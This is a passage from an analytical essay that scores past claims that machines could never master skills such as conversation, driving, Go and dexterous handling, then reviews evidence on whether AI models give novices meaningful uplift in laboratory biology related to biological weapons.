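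The researchers expected the model to fail and registered that prediction in advance. A model has much less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. In an earlier game, even second-generation Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

The model passed. Of the 36 people who completed games of 30 to 100 minutes, 17 correctly picked the human, 16 picked the model, and three were too unsure to count. The sample is small, so Finns might still be able to pick the human about two times in three. Language had been the most reliable way to catch an outsider in imitation games between people, yet here it often misled the judges. In 23 exchanges they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and they were right twice and wrong 15 times.

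In another 14 exchanges, the judges looked for signs of a body in a physical place and did no better than chance. The sample is too small to prove anything, but the result agrees with what Jones and Bergen found about questions on human experience.

The membership argument led to a definite prediction, which was wrong. Segersven and Henttonen attribute part of the result to judges having outdated ideas of what a model can write. They may be right, but the judges were members of the society in question, and this did not help them recognise one another.

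### Climbers and friends

Rock climbers did better. According to Segersven and Henttonen, the model in Segersven and Arminen (2025), *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, got the facts and slang of the sport right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This result supports the body argument more than any of the other tests do. But the cause could instead be a lack of text, since people have probably written far less about how climbers train than about falling in love. If so, a model trained on more of that writing might pass without ever having climbed.

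Imitating a particular person in front of people who know them is harder still. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's private messages. When friends and colleagues compared the system with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, they chose the system in seven of ten rounds. When they compared it with the real author, they chose the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, but with so few rounds the test could have detected only a very large difference.

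The game also gives the players a set topic, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, so that interrogators can't ask the author what they gave him or her for a birthday. This is reasonable in a test of conversational style, but it excludes the questions where having lived the author's life would help most.

### Brooks's forecast

Brooks concedes that language models succeeded without the expected grounding in experience, and he calls their success "head spinning for most researchers, including me".

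On 1 January 2018, five months before OpenAI published its first GPT model, Brooks predicted when there would be a conversational agent that "carries long term context" and does not easily fall into recognizable, repeated patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and systems in use no earlier than 2025.

Brooks's forecast about long-term context was close. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month before 2023 began, but at first it kept nothing from one conversation to the next. In April 2025 the company let it draw on all of a user's past chats. Brooks's condition about patterns is harder to score because he didn't say how easily a system would have to fall into them to fail. GPT-4.5 without a persona was usually recognizable as a machine within five minutes, while GPT-5 with one passed as human for fifteen. Overall, the forecast was good, and much better than the theory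 of grounding would have suggested.

In the same list, Brooks predicts that no robot before 2050 will have any real idea of the existence of humans "in the way that a six year old understands humans". A judge can check whether an agent remembers last month's conversation, but Brooks doesn't say what a robot would have to do to show a six-year-old's understanding, so people may still disagree in 2050 about whether this prediction was right.

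### Borrowed membership

Collins has revised his argument. In 2024 he wrote that the new models are embedded in human language in a much more human-like way than earlier programs were. He now objects that they never had the early upbringing in which children learn to tell truth from lies. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it fluently listed six books as his. One seems not to exist, and two were altered titles of other people's books.

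In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne argue that the intelligence is in the humans whose writing the models draw on. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* takes a related view, comparing the models to print and internet search as ways to access what other people have created.

The models did get their language from people, but so do children, and nobody concludes that a child's conversation is really her parents' work. Pointing this out in defence of the membership argument also concedes its main point, that fluency comes only from belonging to a society. If a program can become fluent by training on what a society's members have written, it does not have to belong to that society.

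The new position is also difficult to refute. In 2023 ChatGPT failed at an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show with three doors, and about a year later language models could solve it. Collins and Thorne say the models had not become better at reasoning. They think people had written about the altered puzzle in the meantime or had corrected the models by hand. They then invented another version, which the models and a panel of people answered very differently, and they expect the models to catch up on that one too. On this account, a model's failures count against its intelligence, but its later successes don't count in its favor because they are credited to the people who wrote the text. Testing this account would require giving a model a problem that nobody had yet solved in writing.

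Collins and Thorne make another claim that is easier to check. They say that new scientific knowledge forms mostly in conversations among small groups of experts, which the models can't access. This argument about missing data could be right about unrecorded talk at the frontier of physics, even though the membership argument was wrong about ordinary conversation.

### Performance and understanding

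Another defence is that passing a test is not the same as understanding. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a man in a room could follow rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language. Jones and Bergen suggest that their test measures how humanlike a program seems more than how intelligent it is. All the results described here concern what programs wrote, so they can't settle whether the programs understood it.

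But most of the critics also expected the lack of understanding to show in the machine's replies, and that can be scored. Descartes's claim has failed for ordinary typed conversation. Landgrebe and Smith's claim has failed too if an hour of typed conversation with strangers, on any subject, counts as convincing dialogue. If "full generality" demands more, they would need to say what test would show it. Collins's 2018 claim has failed on fluency. His severe Turing test is a higher standard, and it had not been met among the rock climbers.

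Bender and Koller made both a prediction about what a machine could say and a claim about meaning. They predicted that their octopus would give itself away when asked for help against a bear, but a present-day chatbot gives sensible advice about bears and sticks. Their claim that form alone can't supply meaning is unaffected, because it follows from how they define meaning, and no reply from a machine could count against it. They could also point out that developers now train chatbots on more than form alone, using people's ratings of the chatbots' answers and often pictures. That would protect the argument about pure text, but it would then no longer apply to most of the chatbots people use.

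## Which kinds of argument failed, and did the optimists forecast any better?

Fourteen claims are definite enough to score. They come from the cases of handwriting, Go, driving, robot hands and conversation, and from Dreyfus's forecast about chess. The last column of the table gives the years until a machine met the standard. A plus sign means no machine had met it by December 2026.

| Who and when | Skill | Argument | Standard | Outcome | Years |
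|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Conversation | No-rules | Pick the right sense of "pen" | Failed | 59 |
| Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003 | Handwriting | No-rules | Read a scrawled check as most adults can | Right about the method only | 11 |
| Levy and Murnane, 2004 | Driving | No-rules | Turn left across oncoming traffic | Right about the method only | 16 |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Chess | Intuition | Make significant progress on a digital computer | Failed | 32 |
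| The New York Times, 1997 | Go | Intuition | Beat a human champion | Failed | 19 |
| Turing, 1948 | Conversation | Body | Learn a language without senses or movement | Failed | 77 |
| Descartes, 1637 | Conversation | Unusual cases | Reply sensibly to whatever anyone says | Failed for typed conversation | 388 |
| Landgrebe and Smith, 2019 | Conversation | Unusual cases | Converse convincingly on any subject | Failed, if an hour of typing counts | 7 |
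| Autor, 2014 | Driving | Unusual cases | Handle detours and traffic police without a person's help | Held so far | 12+ |
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | Conversation | Missing data | Give useful advice on fighting off a bear | Failed | 6 at most |
| Holson, 2025 | Hands | Missing data | Do chores such as spreading peanut butter without force sensors | Failed | 0.3 |
| Brooks, 2025 | Hands | Missing data | Match human hands after learning from ordinary cameras | Held so far | 1+ |
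| Collins, 2018 | Conversation | Membership | Be fluent in a natural language | Failed | 7 |
| Collins, 2018 | Conversation | Membership | Pass a severe Turing test | Held so far | 8+ |

Some of the dates are rough. Bar-Hillel's 59 years, for instance, are counted to 2019, when programs first scored above 90 percent on sentences like his. Turing and Autor were also more tentative than a table can show. Turing only feared that language would need a body, and Autor was describing the Google car of 2014.

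### How the six arguments fared

The no-rules argument was right that engineers couldn't write down how to read messy handwriting or judge a gap in traffic, but wrong that machines therefore couldn't do these things. Programs learned to do them from examples. The argument still counts against programs written by hand, but hardly anyone now tries to build these skills that way.

The intuition argument failed for both board games. Its defenders may have described expert players well, but a machine can win without choosing moves the way experts do. It is also easy to see who won a board game. People could argue for much longer about whether a machine had matched an expert at a skill that has no score.

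The argument that a machine needs a body to hold a conversation failed because people have written so much about having a body that a program can learn about it from text. A weak form of the argument still holds for robot hands, but only as a point about engineering difficulty.

The unusual-cases argument has the best record of the six. It explains why driverless cars came so late and still need help, and why a Go program that outplays every professional can lose to a trick. It has held up as an argument about reliability, but it hasn't proved that a machine can't have the skill at all.

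The missing-data argument is about particular records, so it has failed in some cases and held up in others. Holson thought pictures left out the forces that a robot needs, and he was proved wrong within four months. The claim about human dexterity has held up so far, but it is only a year old. People are poor judges of what a record contains, but they can test their guesses by training a program on it.

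The membership argument failed on fluency because a society's writing contains most of what an outsider needs to sound like a member. The harder claim, that insiders can still tell the machine from a member, remains, and so far rock climbers can do this.

The four arguments based on how people have or acquire a skill did worse than the two about rare situations and missing records. A machine can do a job without working the way people do, but it still has to deal with rare situations, and it can't learn from information that was never recorded. None of the five cases tests the teaching argument, because in all of them the machine did the job itself.

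### The optimists' dates

In a 1957 talk, which he and Newell published the next year, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion. He also predicted that by then a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. None of the first three had happened by 1967, and the chess prediction came true only in 1997.

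Simon and Dreyfus were therefore both partly wrong about chess. Simon was right that an ordinary digital computer could become champion, but he expected it much earlier than it happened. Dreyfus correctly doubted that it would happen soon but misjudged what it would take.

Driving followed a similar pattern. Economists doubted that anybody could program a car to make a left turn, while car and technology executives promised self-driving cars within a few years. The executives on Brooks's chart missed every target date that had passed by the end of 2025, some by seven years. Waymo did open a driverless taxi service near Phoenix in 2020, so a prediction of one service in one area by that year would have been correct.

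Optimists still make ambitious forecasts. In October 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the company's taxi service in Austin, which had started with 30 cars, would grow to 500 by the end of the year. By November he said only that it would double. The head of a humanoid robot company has forecast that humanoid robots will be in 10 percent of American households by 2030.

Skeptics and optimists can both be wrong about the same skill, partly because they are predicting different events. A single good demonstration refutes the claim that machines can't do something, but optimists usually promise widespread use. Brooks blames many bad forecasts on people who conflate the two. He thinks a research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that a technology has to be in wide use for more than fifty years before it reshapes an economy.

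### What researchers expected

Executives have products to sell, so surveys of researchers are a fairer test of optimism. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has led several. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which asked 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016 when machines would be able to do 32 tasks and several whole jobs. Each researcher answered about only some of them. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance.

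| Task | Even odds by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Done by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee | 2022 | Not done |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | Done by February 2023 |
| Write simple, readable programs in Python | 2024 | Done by February 2023 |
| Drive trucks better and more cheaply than people | 2027 | Not yet due |
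| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres, on two legs | 2028 | Not yet due, but probably feasible since April 2026 |
| Beat the best Go players after playing no more games than they have | 2034 | Not yet due |

The three verdicts of "done" come from Levermore (2023), who checked which of the tasks machines had publicly managed by then.

Laundry is the clearest miss. In September 2026, more than four years after the forecast date, Figure's robot still took over five minutes to fold four towels. By 2019, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of folding laundry had already moved from 2022 to about 2029. In a survey that year, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 16 researchers gave a median chance of 55 percent that machines would do it within ten years.

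The forecast about running was, if anything, too cautious. In April 2026 a humanoid robot beat the human half-marathon record, at an average pace faster than the human record pace for five kilometres. The forecast about trucks comes due next year. Waymo's trouble on freeways, where long-distance trucks do most of their driving, is a bad sign, but the forecast gave only even odds, so a single miss would not refute it.

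The Go forecast was about a machine that learns as quickly as a person. It was not a failure to foresee AlphaGo, which had already beaten Lee Sedol two months before the survey began. As background, Grace and colleagues told the researchers they surveyed that Lee had probably played 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo a hundred million against itself.

A whole batch of forecasts can show more than any single one. Levermore judged that machines had done ten of the 32 tasks by February 2023, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of

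(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecasters gave, and o is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent earns 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. If they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, their score would have been about 0.27, and if they had expected everything that much sooner, 0.29. So they had the overall pace about right.

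They were much less good at telling which tasks would come first. Suppose that somebody knew nothing about the individual tasks and gave each of them the same chance, 9 in 32, or 28 percent. That person's score would have been

(10 × 0.72² + 22 × 0.28²) / 32 ≈ 0.22

which is almost as good as the researchers' 0.21. Levermore is more impressed, because he got a score of 0.31 when he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random. But he reports only one such shuffle, and the flat forecast is harder to beat. His method is also slightly unfair to the researchers, since he rounded many of their probabilities down. By his account, machines had progressed faster than they expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

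Researchers later became more cautious about many of the tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compared 18 of the 2016 forecasts with those from surveys in 2022 and 2023, and found that 15 had moved later. The date for truck driving also moved later. An earlier version of the paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that researchers expected it to be 17 years before a robot could install the electrical wiring in a new house.

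In programming, by contrast, experts have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. A model reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasts for 2025 were about right on test scores overall but too low on AI companies' revenue growth.

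All these dates depend a lot on how the question is worded. Researchers give later dates when asked how likely a milestone is within a given number of years than when asked when it will reach a given probability. In the 2023 survey, machines that outperform people at every task were 34 years away with the first wording and 17 with the second. A shift of a few years between surveys therefore means little unless the question stayed the same.

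### Brooks's list of 2018

Sceptics seldom put dates on their predictions. The best-documented exception is Brooks, who published dated predictions about cars, robots and AI, and space travel on 1 January 2018. He has scored them every January since, and in the summer of 2026 he gave verdicts on the last items dated before 2030. At the start of 2026 he judged that his predictions had held up pretty well and that he had been a little too optimistic overall.

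Of the 53 dates in Brooks's list, 36 are "no earlier than" dates, and six more are "not in my lifetime", by which he means not before 2050. Only ten are years by which he predicts something will happen. A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the thing happens sooner, so the list can easily show that Brooks was too gloomy but hardly ever that he was too hopeful. Only one of the ten predictions with a deadline concerns a human skill. He predicts that dexterous robot hands will be generally available by 2040, and adds "I hope!"

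Lower limits on dates are still useful because an early success would show that they were too pessimistic. Brooks thinks many readers found his very pessimistic in 2018. He gave 2028 as the earliest date for robots that help old people wash and get out of bed, and for robots that carry a parcel from the van to inside the front door. In mid-2026 he knew of no convincing demonstration of either.

Some of his scoring is open to dispute:

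- *The next big thing.* He predicted that something "beyond deep learning" would become the next big thing in AI between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as a success. But language models are deep learning. He explains in the same scorecard that they use the same sort of networks with many more layers.
- *Conversation.* He marks himself as too optimistic about a conversational agent with long-term context, although ChatGPT could draw on a user's past chats by April 2025. His reason is partly that no agent yet talks as though it understands human emotions and expectations, which his prediction did not require.
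- *Taxis.* In January 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that look like the predicted event but aren't what companies had promised. This allows him not to count Waymo's San Francisco service, because remote staff can help the cars. For his forecast about 50 cities, on the other hand, he now lets such services count, which makes it harder for him to be right.
- *Early verdicts.* He called that same forecast correct about 18 months before its date. He will very probably turn out to be right, but 2028 has not arrived.

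Even with these items counted against him, his record on cars and robots is far better than the executives'. He readily admits that he did not foresee conversational language models.

### Why the catalogue misleads

People remember failed claims because they make good stories. Susskind opens his paper with three claims by Autor and his colleagues about what machines could not do, all of which soon seemed wrong. One, from 2013, was that machines could not readily take orders and wait at tables. Susskind responds that later that year two American restaurant chains announced plans to install 100,000 tablets for ordering and paying. But a tablet doesn't bring the food, so it does only part of a waiter's job.

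Autor and the economist David Dorn had also named personal care that year. Susskind's counterexamples are a therapeutic toy seal and a small talking robot in Japan. Nobody quotes the claim as a famous prediction, but it has held for thirteen years if personal care means lifting somebody out of bed.

Critics also mostly write about skills that engineers are already trying to automate, since there is little point in arguing that machines can't do something nobody is trying to make them do. The skills in the record were therefore probably more likely than most to be automated soon.

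Vague claims, such as Brooks's forecast about a six-year-old's understanding, are left out of this comparison. Both skeptics and optimists also changed their standards. Collins first asked for fluency and later for a human upbringing. The car industry's goal changed from a family car that drives itself anywhere to a taxi that runs on mapped streets with staff on call.

The table has only fourteen claims, and they are not independent. Nine failed outright, and six of those nine were claims about conversation that failed because of language models. Those six are closer to one result than to six, since most of them would not have failed if language models had stopped improving in 2018.

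### How much a past record should count

To judge a familiar argument that a skill will be beyond machines for the next ten years, we should check whether people make it more often about skills that machines fail to master in that time than about skills they do master. This is better than counting how often the argument has failed before, because that count depends on how many skills machines have taken over in general, whether or not anyone made the argument about them.

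The likelihood ratio, L, measures this. It is the share of the skills that held out about which people made the argument, divided by the same share for the skills that fell. The rule for using it is

odds after hearing the argument = odds before × L

All the numbers in the following example are illustrative. Of 100 skills, 80 fell to machines within ten years and 20 held out, so the odds that the next skill will hold out start at 20 to 80, or a 20 percent chance. People made three arguments about some of these skills:

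| Argument | Skills that held out (of 20) | Skills that fell (of 80) | How often it failed | L | Chance that the next skill holds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 80% | 1 | 20% |
| B | 15 | 20 | 57% | 3 | 43% |
| C | 5 | 40 | 89% | 0.5 | 11% |

For B, L is 15/20 divided by 20/80, which is 3. The odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, so the chance is 3 in 7, or 43 percent.

Argument A failed in 40 of 50 cases, but hearing it should not change anyone's forecast, because people applied it to half of the skills that fell and half of those that held out. Argument B also failed more often than not, yet hearing it should more than double the estimated chance that a skill will hold out. Argument C is evidence against its own conclusion, because people applied it mostly to skills that were about to fall.

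Nobody can fill in such a table for the real arguments, because that would require a list of skills drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, including skills nobody had argued about. With only fourteen claims, one or two new cases could eliminate a ratio of 3.

At a rough guess, the no-rules argument is probably close to A, because people can't state the rules for reading handwriting, which machines have learned, or for using their hands, which machines haven't. It may even be closer to C. Susskind quotes a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2016), that AI can probably take over any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought. People can't explain how they do many of those tasks. The unusual-cases argument may be closer to B, but the main evidence for that is driving, and the argument's two failures in conversation are evidence against it.

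## Does hands-on laboratory skill limit AI help with biological weapons?

A chatbot can't do laboratory work itself, but people fear that it might teach someone how to make biological weapons. Some scholars of these weapons doubt that it could teach much, because they think laboratory work depends on skills that people can't learn from text, however good.

An AI system with no laboratory skill could still help someone make a biological weapon by helping them gain that skill or do without it. The best evidence therefore comes from trials that measure uplift, which is how much better people perform with AI than without it.

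### Instructions without their authors

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, made the historical case in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Kathleen Vogel had made a similar one in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), arguing that analysts focus too much on materials and information and too little on the people who have to make them work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026) applies the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She writes that since the 1980s people have told the same "de-skilling" story about one new technology after another, that it brings biological weapons within reach of less skilled people.

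Her main evidence comes from the Soviet Union, where an institute designed two weapons and sent them to other plants for production, with samples and extensive written instructions. The plants' staff couldn't produce either weapon until the designers came to help. One plant, in Kazakhstan, took five years to succeed. A visiting team filled the gaps in knowledge by working beside the local staff, but adapting the instructions to the plant, its people and its surroundings took three more years of experiments. The weapon it produced differed slightly from the institute's design.

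This is strong evidence that documents were not enough, even for professionals with state support. Collins found the same problem among builders of the TEA-laser. But the evidence is weaker when applied to AI, because a chatbot, unlike a document, can answer questions. The visiting designers could find out what was going wrong and suggest something else to try, and a chatbot can do some of that if a person describes the problem or sends a photograph.

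Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that people without basic training can't tell good advice from bad, and that experiments have found critical errors in instructions written by AI. She argues that even perfect advice is only words and doesn't give the reader the skill to carry it out. She also thinks critics define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that somebody could write down. Some of it belongs to one person, who may not know she has it. Some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team splits up, and some is in an organisation's habits.

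A chatbot cannot pass on knowledge that existed only within a team that has broken up. But someone may be able to get the same result without that knowledge, just as Deep Blue won at chess without a grandmaster's knowledge.

Finally, she argues that turning a dangerous organism into a weapon takes further stages of development, each of which needs its own skills. Secret programmes also tend to be organised in ways that make learning harder. A study of one early stage therefore can't show how likely the whole project is to succeed, and this limitation applies to every trial so far, whatever its results.

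Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with an estimated billion dollars and its own doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult made mistakes at several stages of a biological attack, which harmed nobody. Olvera attributes the failure to the experts' lack of experience with the particular steps involved. A reader who has worked with DNA replied that the cult was freakishly incompetent and that the next group may not be. One failure can't establish which explanation is right, but it does show that money and degrees were not enough.

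### Can the missing part be put into words?

Brent and McKelvey (2025) present the opposing case for RAND in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They think safety assessments rely on tacit knowledge for reassurance it can't provide. Stephen Turner explains their reasoning in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026). They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has yet put into words. They propose dividing it into separate capabilities and asking whether an AI model can give useful guidance in words for each one. If it can for all of them, they conclude that no barrier is left.

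Brent and McKelvey offer two kinds of evidence. The first is the case of the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training and learned to make a bomb from the internet. His notes describe choosing between alternatives and repeatedly dealing with problems his sources had not prepared him for. Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry harder than the laboratory work needed for viruses. The second is a set of conversations with three AI models from 2024. They judged that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a virus.

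Breivik is a good counterexample to the claim that nobody can learn difficult and dangerous technical work alone. His case doesn't show how often people succeed, because those who try and give up rarely leave a record. It also involved bomb-making rather than biology. The conversations are even weaker evidence. An expert who finds a machine's instructions accurate has shown that the machine can give accurate instructions, but not that a beginner could carry them out.

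Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, accept in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that some skills are hard to put into words, but say it is more useful to ask how long they take to learn. They estimate that beginners can learn basic manual skills in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to work out the cause of a new kind of failure takes years. They call this expert judgement a real barrier, but argue that causing harm may not require it.

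Separating the skills in this way is better than treating "tacit knowledge" as one thing that a person has or lacks. The evidence that the basic skills are easy is less convincing. Jia and colleagues point to the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that American universities awarded in 2022, and to the 7,500 students who enter a yearly competition in engineering living things. These graduates and competitors show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, which few sceptics deny, but most of them had teachers, so their success does not show that people can learn it alone.

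### Better than 94 percent of virologists

Much of the alarm began with SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a written test that covers practical laboratory problems of the kind researchers usually learn about from colleagues. Each question has a list of statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

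This counts against a version of the missing-data argument. If troubleshooting know-how were absent from the written record, a model trained mostly on text should have done badly. As with the two humanities scholars, more of the skill had been written down than people had assumed. But a written test can cover only know-how that somebody has put into words. It can't measure whether a person's hands are steady, or whether a beginner would notice that something looked wrong and think to ask.

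A study by the company Scale AI and SecureBio brought in the beginner but not the laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments a set of difficult problems to solve on a computer. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models of the time. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the scores were:

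| Who answered | Questions fully right |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5% |
| Virology experts without AI | 22% |
| Novices with AI | 28% |

Across all eight sets of problems in the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. That is a large effect, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The comparison with experts needs some caution, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and only ten novices answered the written questions.

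Two other results from the study matter more for the teaching argument. On a molecular biology test that required no manual skill, novices using models scored 25 percent, about half the 49 percent that models scored alone. On one long design problem, AI did not help at all. Everyone in that part of the study had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI usually helped by finding such papers. Some participants also got incomplete instructions and some models refused to help, so this result is only suggestive.

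The study's conclusion goes beyond its data. Zhang and colleagues write that language models may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge", but nobody in the study touched any equipment. They acknowledge that what happens in a physical laboratory is an urgent open question.

### Ten employees at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Ten employees who had never done laboratory bench work attempted a harmless three-day bench task. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT running the model o1.

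On the first attempt, three of the five participants with ChatGPT finished, as did one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without, and a chemical test confirmed success for three and two respectively. The first result is weak evidence because the groups were so small. If ChatGPT made no difference and four of the ten would have finished anyway, a gap at least this wide in its favour would still appear about 26 percent of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

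The experiment's observations are more useful than its totals. In an earlier version, volunteers could show ChatGPT their equipment through a camera, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had none. Switching to the text version seemed to fix this, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. A colleague at the next bench would have avoided both problems. But these were faults of particular products in 2025, and they are weak evidence about what a machine could teach.

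### The trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a far larger trial from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, including videos. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. Both groups first had four hours of training in how to use such models.

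Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no technical instruction. They were given only a goal for each task and had to work out the method and which materials to request. Three core tasks used safe materials to represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

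| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up exercise | 82% | 78% |
| Cell task (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA task (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus task (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measurement task | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the outcome that the researchers had registered in advance as their main one. Four people with AI finished all three core tasks, compared with five without it. If AI made no difference, AI users would do at least this well relative to the others about 76 percent of the time (P = 0.759). The trial therefore gave no sign that AI helped people finish the tasks.

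The evidence that AI helps looks stronger when the tasks are broken into smaller steps. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. That count overstates the evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps put the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. On the cell task, AI users succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of AI users succeeded, compared with 63 percent of the others.

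AI probably helped a little, mostly by getting people started and further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

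### What nine finishers can show

Only nine people finished, so the result depended on very few people. If two more AI users and two fewer people in the other group had finished, the totals would have been six and three, and the headline would have been that AI doubled the success rate.

Hong and colleagues calculated how likely a trial with so few finishers was to detect a real effect. If AI doubled the odds of finishing, so that about 12 percent of AI users would finish instead of 6.6 percent, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. If AI tripled the odds, so that about 17 percent would finish, the chance was 73 percent.

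The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is similarly uncertain. The estimate is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

The trial still showed that the forecast for the AI group was wrong. Before it began, biology experts and people with a good record in forecasting had predicted that 12 percent would finish without AI and 27 percent with it. If each of the 77 AI users had a 27 percent chance of finishing, we would expect about 21 to finish, and the probability of four or fewer finishing would be about one in a million.

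The forecast was partly wrong because the tasks were harder than the forecasters expected, with or without AI. They predicted that 27% of novices would succeed with AI and 12% without it, a ratio of 2.25, which is still within the trial's confidence interval. The trial therefore refutes their prediction of how many novices would succeed with AI, but not their prediction of how much AI would multiply a novice's chances.

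Which of these matters depends on how the result will be used. A box-folding robot that fails 95 percent of the time is worthless, but rare successes matter with weapons, because a small success rate across many attempts could be serious. The trial, however, supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not require participants to combine the stages into one project, so its 5 or 7 percent does not estimate how many novices could make a dangerous virus.

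Five participants without AI taught themselves all three core tasks from the internet in eight weeks, with almost no experience and no mentor. More than half of their group succeeded at the cell task, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. These results refute, for tasks of this kind, the claim that nobody learns such work without practising beside an expert. The low success rates on the DNA and virus tasks count equally against the view that beginners can learn all the basic skills alone within weeks.

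### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

A low success rate could mean either that participants knew what to do but couldn't do it, which would fit the teaching argument, or that the AI told them to do the wrong thing. In the second case, a better model might have helped.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the conversations and laboratory notebooks to examine the DNA task. Participants first had to pick the right materials from a list and choose a suitable method, which requires no manual skill. The original analysis had recorded that 56 of the 77 AI users requested the right materials. Only 12 succeeded in the end, so most appeared to have failed at the bench.

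But many of those 56 had requested several materials, of which the right ones were only some. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their last attempt:

| Stage of the DNA task | AI users |
|---|---|
| In the AI group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Twelve of the 29 people who had a workable plan succeeded, or 41 percent. The earlier count implied 12 of 56, or 21 percent. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate may be too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better at lab work.

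This is the best evidence so far that the trial partly measured the quality of mid-2025 models and not only the limits of teaching. But it doesn't refute the teaching argument, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Bad advice also fits the sceptics' predictions, since Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that a beginner can't recognise it. An expert with the same chatbot might have seen that the plan was wrong before starting lab work.

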